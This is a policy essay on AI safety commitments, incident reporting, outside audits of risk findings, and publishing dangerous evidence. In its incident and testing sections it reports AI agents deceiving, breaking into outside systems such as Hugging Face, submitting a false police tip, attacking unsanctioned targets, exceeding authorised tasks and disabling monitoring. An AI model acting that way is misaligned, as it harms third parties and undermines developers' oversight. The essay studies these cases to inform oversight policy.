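Some people who want a pause argue that AI companies should act as if they had promised in 2020 to stop if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this argument, companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. It matters little, on this view, whether a model met the condition exactly, because a model that might be dangerous is reason enough to pause.

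A defender of the companies can reply that people were right to reinterpret these signs. In 2020, a deceptive model would have suggested a system capable enough to act on its deception. When deception did appear, it was often in experiments built to provoke it and in models too weak to do much harm. Anyone choosing conditions now also has the benefit of hindsight and can pick the ones that came true. A commitment written in 2020 might have named a milestone that turned out to be harmless, such as a chatbot passing for a person in conversation.

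The reply is convincing for the early cases but weaker after the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, and the agents were skilled enough to break into another company. A company could also use the reply to explain away each warning sign after it appears, and so never have to stop.

Drafters could limit this by writing down why a condition matters as well as what it is. If a commitment said that deception mattered because a capable model could use it to escape control, a company could reasonably discount deception by a model that could barely use a computer, but not by one that had broken into outside systems. A company may still drop a written condition, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

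### Incidents that nobody notices

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police web page, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out filling in forms.

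The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". The nine days between discovery and notification would have missed a 72-hour deadline but met a 15-day one. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before discovery. The tip would not have been reportable under SB 53 anyway, because it injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe.

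In both cases the outsiders had some evidence of what had happened. Hugging Face could see the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, and the police had the tip on file, though they didn't know an AI had written it. Incidents that affect another organisation are therefore easier to check than those confined to the developer's own systems, provided the organisation can tell what caused them. A duty to label an AI agent's actions would help, at least for agents that obey it.

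### What a clean record proves

If detection were perfect, the absence of incidents would be some evidence of safety, and statisticians have a simple formula for how much. Suppose a model performs n independent tasks, each with the same probability p of a serious incident. The chance of no incident at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, set

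(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tasks without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the probability of one per task is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A developer that has run 10,000 tasks without a serious incident can put the rate below about 0.03%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that rate could still mean up to 300 serious incidents a day. The developer would need about three million tasks without a serious incident to lower the bound to one in a million.

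Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The best estimate of the rate of such incidents is therefore about 0.002% per test, with an upper bound of about 0.0055%. If the review had found no cases, the upper bound would have been about 0.002%.

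These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but AI tasks often aren't. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and agents can influence one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could get files from the company's servers. Counting the incident as 700 independent failures would be misleading, because most of those agents joined an attack that others had started.

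The same problem makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose the developer's 10,000 tasks came in ten batches of 1,000, and the agents in a batch either all behave or all join an attack. The developer has then observed only ten trials, and the upper bound on the chance of an attack per batch is about 26%. Later use may also differ from these tasks, since customers bring new tools and purposes. A new model may also behave differently from the one that produced the record.

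Missed incidents weaken the evidence further. If the developer detects only a fraction q of serious incidents, the bound becomes 3/(nq). If it detects one in ten, the 10,000 tasks without a detected incident show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rule that lifted a restriction after a year without reported incidents would also need an outside test of what fraction of serious incidents the developer's monitors detect.

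### Reasons to hide an incident

An incident trigger also gives a developer a reason not to report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident leads to a pause that costs the developer $50 million. If the developer hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it must pause anyway and pay a fine. Hiding is cheaper on average unless the fine is above $200 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and with a fine of that size, hiding would be cheaper on average unless the developer thought the chance of being caught was above 98%. Lawsuits and lost customers would make hiding an incident more expensive, but they can also follow an honest report.

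Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, the public count was far too low to use as an indicator. But the complaint also cites problems that OpenAI had itself reported, including agents that could disable monitoring, and this may lead other companies to publish less. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, which affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

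Protecting employees who speak up makes concealment riskier. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response to the report. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed strange activity in a software store might not qualify, although the warning signs at OpenAI appeared in one.

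A rule could also be more lenient toward developers that report incidents promptly. A prompt report might lead to an investigation, with a restriction only if the investigators found a serious unresolved fault, while the discovery of a concealed incident would lead to an immediate restriction. In the example above, if an investigation cost the developer $5 million instead of $50 million, and discovered concealment still led to the full pause, a 20% chance of discovery would make reporting cheaper than concealment even without a fine. The leniency would have to exclude the most dangerous incidents, or a developer could avoid a necessary pause by reporting on time.

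A commenter on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the restrictive terms OpenAI had demanded for the investigation. The commenter wanted legislators to consider requiring outside investigations of incidents above a preset severity, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates plane crashes. This would stop a developer from restricting what investigators could examine, but someone would first have to learn of the incident and know enough to judge its severity.

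## How outsiders can check a developer's own finding that a threshold is crossed

An investigation after an incident comes too late to guide a developer's decision to build or release the model. Under companies' safety frameworks, the developer makes that decision earlier, by testing the model and finding whether it has reached a dangerous capability. Outsiders now check some of these findings, but the amount of evidence they see varies widely, and almost none of them can overrule the company.

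### How a company makes its determination

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same procedure. Each company describes a dangerous capability in words and chooses tests relevant to it. Its staff, often with outside specialists, test a new model, and experts interpret the results. An executive or committee then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company's framework calls for the safeguards listed for that level.

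The threshold descriptions leave a lot to judgment. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) quotes the ones the three companies were using at the time. Google's threshold was a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". Two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was significant or meaningful. This mattered little when models were weak, because a model that fails easy biology questions is below the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass those questions, whether they have crossed the threshold depends on how the company interprets its own wording.

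Karnofsky proposed six AI capabilities that could serve as tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert, and helping a moderately funded state programme build far more damaging weapons. Two concern cyberattacks: strengthening a moderately funded state programme, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. He looked for threats that had a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and that could be hard to safeguard against adequately.

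Karnofsky also wanted each description to be specific enough for someone to design a "limit eval", his term for the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeded, no harder practical test would remain to show that the model was safe, so he thought the company should assume a strong possibility that the model had the dangerous capability.

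A company can still use cheaper tests if a model must be able to pass them in order to pass the limit eval. For example, a model that cannot spot a basic mistake in a laboratory procedure is unlikely to get an amateur through the whole task. An outside reviewer can examine that reasoning without repeating the experiment.

### When a company reports a crossing

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of precautions, ASL-3, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these precautions was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model had crossed this threshold. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the safeguards provisionally.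 They included programs called classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and tighter security for the model's weights.

In one of the tests, Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The company had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit to settle the decision.

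A rule is easier for outsiders to check if it requires safeguards unless the company can show that the danger is absent than if it requires them only after the danger is proven. Under the first kind of rule, outsiders need only find a serious gap in the company's argument that the model is safe, whereas under the second they would have to prove that the model is dangerous, usually without access to the version that has no safeguards.

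Outsiders also need to know whether the safeguards work after the company announces them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Readers of the 2025 announcement could not have discovered this gap. It led Anthropic to change its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

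OpenAI made a more definite finding in 2026, when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

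Outsiders have some reason to believe a company that reports that its model has crossed a threshold, because the finding brings expensive safeguards and may delay a product. But a frightening rating can also advertise a powerful model. A finding that the model is below the threshold deserves more suspicion, because it suits the company and is harder to confirm. One successful attack on a well-defended network is strong evidence that a model can carry out such attacks, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester gave up too early.

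### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, in which it argues how large each risk is. An outsider who shows that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore no longer point to a promised pause, and can mostly only point out weaknesses in Anthropic's argument about the risk.

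*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that it had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

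Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He replied that Anthropic had often accepted commercial costs for safety, and gave its biological safeguards as an example. He wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with weapons, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them this way. His examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts such costs, but they don't show when it will do so again.

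The company can also move the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds revised since the previous report in February for the automation of AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed the changes, so readers can object to them. But a developer that chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result can avoid an unwelcome finding at any of these three steps, and an outside check of the test covers only one.

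### Reviews of a company's risk report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of such a report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, was a co-author. The company released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

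METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, it reviewed the report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the report, then a revised one that it expected Anthropic to publish in similar form. Besides assessing a company's case, reviewers can therefore sometimes get the company to correct it.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack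 of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. A reviewer could not have waited for that evidence if the model had not yet been released or was used only inside the company.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was harsher. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low". The three METR researchers' best guess was that the new estimate was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would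 detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assurance based on limited capability lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about the models that followed, and someone has to repeat the check for each more capable model.

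Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review but did not, and they changed none of their conclusions while it was checking the text. Readers can't know whether a company has vetoed other reviews, so a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have vetoed an unfavourable one.

A reviewer who relies on the company's tests learns less than one who runs independent tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's test catches 60% of real crossings and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a crossing falls to about 9.5%. If an outsider then runs an independent test of the same quality and also finds nothing, it falls to about 4.2%. An outsider who only rereads the company's results may find a mistake, but if there isn't one, the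 chance stays at about 9.5%.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic could thus agree about the danger and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. This is awkward for a trigger, because the obligation depends on that determination. METR could not declare the threshold crossed on Anthropic's behalf. It could publish its own view, although the company withheld much of the evidence behind METR's related study.

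Reviews of a single company also give outsiders little basis for comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked how likely it was that AI agents used inside each company would start running outside its control. If developers are to rely on each other's restraint, a common question is more useful than separate reports in which each company chooses its own terms.

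### Testing by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the government's science department, tests the model itself. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, provides the strongest outside evidence so far for a company's own finding that a threshold is crossed. The report describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI can break in without human help. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately included a way to compromise it.

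Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would put the model's true success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In a blog post on the test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute put the median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 and said that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

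The conditions favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Zero Energy is also a single simulated network, whereas part of OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, so the network was not trivially easy. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the results don't show what a customer could make it do with the safeguards on.

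AISI can also publish findings that a company would not welcome. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model, during a cybersecurity test, would attack targets it had no permission to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. Another AI system simulated the whole setting, so the model did no real damage.

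That test measured how the model tends to behave, which a capability threshold may not cover. Whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold doesn't settle whether it behaves safely enough to release. AISI has no power to block a release because of a model's capabilities or its behavior. It also depends on developers to give it unreleased models and switch off their safeguards, so it can't be sure of testing models that a company doesn't want to share.

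### A model that outsiders never tested

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

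OpenAI's decision to give up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good sign, but outsiders learned of it only through the company and the press. They can't test the model, so they don't know how far it fell short of OpenAI's standard or whether a commercial problem made the decision easier. They also can't work out the standard from one failure. They would need to compare the model's results with those of the models OpenAI released before and after it.

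### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make that comparison. In October 2026 Anthropic became the first to put Amodei's proposal into effect, with METR as the first evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

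Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It has given up its right to veto METR's publications. It can still require METR to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

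These terms are much better than those for the October review. An evaluator with access to the raw results can find out which tests the company ran but left out of its report, and whether staff disagreed about the determination, which nobody can learn from a finished report.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

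In its October and November reviews, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned an important determination, which counts against the suspicion that it would go easy on the company. The reviews do not resolve the point about authority. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company, which covers one conflict of interest but not those arising from friendships or the hope of being invited back.

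Staff numbers also limit how much outside evaluators can check. Anthropic's monitors check more than a billion agent decisions a month. Six researchers who each read 20 records of agents' work a day would read 30,000 in 250 working days. If one record in 100,000 contained serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 30,000 would have only about a 26% chance of including a single case. Evaluators therefore have to use the company's monitoring software to choose which records to read, and they have to test that software before they trust it.

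In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raised a more basic problem, which even a large and fully independent team would face. Auditing and verification depend on clear safety claims that someone can confirm or refute, and she thinks companies do not yet make them. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Until then, an evaluator's verdict is mostly an expert opinion, and evaluators with the same access may reasonably disagree.

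### Audits by agreement and by law

Six AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The pledge goes beyond self-policing if companies give outsiders access like METR's, but each company can decide how much access to give.

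Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are mandatory, a developer will not be able to cancel one after an unfavourable result. But a developer could train, use and replace a model between two audits. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they could also approve a developer whose framework set a badly chosen threshold.

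The table compares these arrangements, on the assumption that developers hire and pay the auditor in both kinds of audit, as companies do for financial audits.

| Form of check | Who chooses and pays | What the checker sees | What it may publish | Can it overrule the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's published report | No appointed checker | What the company prints | Anything | No |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic's internal report | What Anthropic did not veto or redact | No |
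| UK government testing | The government pays; the developer decides on early access | The model, sometimes with safeguards off | Its own findings | No |
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Its own assessments, apart from a few protected categories | No |
| White House Accord audits | The developer | What the developer agrees to show | What the developer agrees to | No |
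| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer, under a legal duty | Evidence of compliance | Depends on the law's confidentiality rules | No, but the state can act on a violation |

Like a financial auditor, an outside AI evaluator can't overrule the company it examines. But an auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and investors, lenders and regulators act on the refusal. An AI evaluator's criticism has no such automatic consequence. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, which would at least stop a company from withdrawing its cooperation. These requirements would not necessarily let a regulator act on what the evaluators found. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because he thought it set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have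 handled the bill better.

Without waiting for a law, a company could give its evaluators more influence by promising to treat a threshold as crossed whenever they found a crossing plausible. Under that promise, METR's November finding would have triggered the response. This would cause more false alarms and give the company a reason to pick lenient evaluators, so someone else would have to appoint them.

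## When the evidence for a trigger is itself dangerous to publish

Even an evaluator with full access to a company may be unable to show the public the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. In the weapons example, the most convincing evidence would be a record of a model guiding an amateur through making a weapon, including every question the amateur asked and every mistake the model corrected. Publishing that record would let anyone check the finding, but it would also give instructions to people who wanted to make a weapon.

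### What publication can give away

The most obvious hazard is evidence that contains instructions. A reader can use a transcript of a successful attack, or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, to repeat what the tester did. The tester can usually leave the instructions out and still publish the result, such as how many amateurs finished a test task.

The result alone can also do harm, because people search harder for something once they know it exists. Suppose a group is considering a search for a new method of attack that would cost $5 million, and success would be worth $20 million to them. If they think they have a 10% chance of success, the search is worth $2 million on average, so they don't begin. If they hear that someone else has succeeded and raise their estimate to 50%, the search is worth $10 million, so they begin. A public trigger can't avoid this hazard entirely, since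 everyone who hears that a model has crossed a threshold learns that the capability is within reach.

Publishing the evidence can also make a company lose its lead over competitors. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A rival that learned which training methods had worked could copy them without paying for the failed experiments. The company suffers most of this harm, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing. But disclosure can also harm the public if it speeds up a race between companies or states. OpenAI accepted some of this harm when it published its pretraining losses.

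### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR faced this conflict when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

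Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The main figure METR could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

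Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe, among other things, intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

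A reader therefore can't reconstruct METR's conclusion. The published estimates fall on both sides of the doubling that Anthropic's policy uses as its threshold, and METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that readers can't assess. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. The evidence that remains includes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Full publication might not have settled the question either, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

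The public version of Anthropic's August risk report also hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold. It acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it made Anthropic seem clearly below the threshold when the case was borderline.

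### The cryptographic weaknesses

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with a Claude model. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The company was much more guarded in December about findings that did affect systems in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

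The public learned enough to take precautions. The companies supported the government's call to switch sooner to newer encryption, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to switch their own systems by the middle of 2027. Other organisations can do the same without knowing what is wrong with the old encryption. A rule written in advance could also make the response public while keeping the evidence secret. That could work at least for precautions people were already planning to take, but few people would accept a halt to AI training without seeing the evidence.

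Outsiders find it much harder to tell how serious the weaknesses are. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, but nobody could check this without the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

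Hints of a discovery also get out when a company keeps it partly secret. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes employees posting vaguely on social media and researchers claiming to have seen the findings. Some of these hints may have concerned other work, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Even so, a company that plans to keep a discovery secret should expect people to suspect its existence fairly soon.

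In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a weakness and respond. But she argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She also credited the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open research and attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

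Her argument supports testing models for dangerous capabilities even when the tester can't publish the results, since the danger exists whether or not anyone looks for it. It also counts against keeping the details secret forever, because independent experts can't find mistakes in work they never see.

### Publishing less than the full evidence

An appointed tester can examine everything and publish only whether the model has crossed the threshold. This gives away no instructions and very little about the company's methods. The public has to trust that the tester is skilled and independent, and that the company showed the tester the right model. A plain "no" can be as misleading as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", so the tester should also be able to answer "we cannot rule it out". Reporting on ten closely spaced thresholds would tell the public more, but it would also let rivals estimate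 the score closely.

Drafters can also give different people different amounts of detail. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to be open with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would give trusted parties, such as their home governments, the information they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, described how this could work for a large training run. A company might tell the public only that its security met its commitments, but give the government its rating on a five-level security scale and the details of its protections.

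For many other facts, such as the expected training compute and the dates of the run, Belfield leaves the choice open and asks drafters to weigh the commercial cost against the public benefit. He also suggests that governments check the facts against each other. If a company forecast a modest model but planned an unusually long run with a lot of compute and data, officials would have reason to ask questions. Competitors that exchanged such plans directly might break competition law, so he suggests passing the information through a third party or a government. An agreement between rivals to limit AI development might also break competition law.

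Tiers of access leave the public, and foreign governments, trusting the officials in the upper tier.

Testers can publish more when they use a harmless proxy for the dangerous task, such as Karnofsky's laboratory task with a harmless organism or the UK institute's simulated company network. A tester could publish how every participant performed without explaining how to make a weapon or break into a real company. Readers would still have to trust that the proxy was as hard as the real task, and the people best able to judge this are often specialists who can't discuss the real task openly.

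Cryptography allows an unusually direct demonstration, because some of its problems are very hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. An inspector could secretly create a problem that should be impossible to solve and ask the company for the answer. A correct answer would show that the company had a working method without revealing the method. This test would not work for a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical.

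Delayed publication works for information that becomes less dangerous over time. Once most systems have switched to newer encryption, details of the old weaknesses will be much less useful to attackers, though they could still expose stored messages. Commercial secrets also lose value as competitors catch up, so METR's redacted evidence might do little harm in two years, but instructions for making a weapon would remain dangerous. A delay leaves the public relying on someone's word during the period when the trigger matters most. The rule should set a publication date in advance and let someone other than the company decide whether to extend it, because otherwise the company could postpone publication indefinitely.

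### Committing to a record without revealing it

A tester can prove that a secret record existed on a certain date by publishing its hash, a short string of characters that a hash function can compute from any file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find two files that give the same string.

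Suppose 5 of 40 amateurs complete the harmless laboratory task with a model's help, and the threshold is a 10% success rate. The tester wants to keep the result secret for now but be unable to change it later.

1. The tester writes a record that names the model, the test, the threshold, the result and the date.
2. A computer picks a random value *r*, which is 256 binary digits long.
3. The tester combines the two, calculates *h* = H(*r*, record), where H is the hash function, and publishes *h* somewhere that neither the tester nor the company can alter, such as several newspapers.
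4. The tester keeps the record and *r* secret.
5. If a dispute arises, the tester gives both to a court or inspector, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

The random value *r* prevents outsiders from guessing the result, because they would also have to guess *r*, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Without it, an outsider who knew the wording of the record could hash all 41 possible versions, from 0 to 40 successes, and see which one matched.

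If the hashes match, the court knows that nobody has altered the record since the tester published *h*, but not whether the test was sound. The hashes would also match if the tester had falsely recorded 2 successes instead of 5, if the company had supplied a weakened model, or if the task had been much easier than making a weapon. The court would need a witness, the original data or a repeat of the test to check for any of these problems.

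A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of two records, one above the threshold and one below, and later reveal whichever was convenient. The rule should therefore allow only one numbered commitment for each test of each model. It should count a failure to produce the record as a crossing, because otherwise a tester could hide a crossing by losing *r*. Committing to the test plan before the test begins would prevent anyone from moving the threshold after seeing the result. The tester could hash each line of the record with a separate random value, which would let it show an inspector the success rate without revealing the method.

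All of this depends on the hash function remaining secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms they found weaknesses in, but they say the federal government's new encryption standards are unaffected. One of those standards is built from hash functions, which is reassuring but does not prove that every use of hash functions is safe. A tester could publish hashes from two unrelated functions, so that a forger would have to break both.

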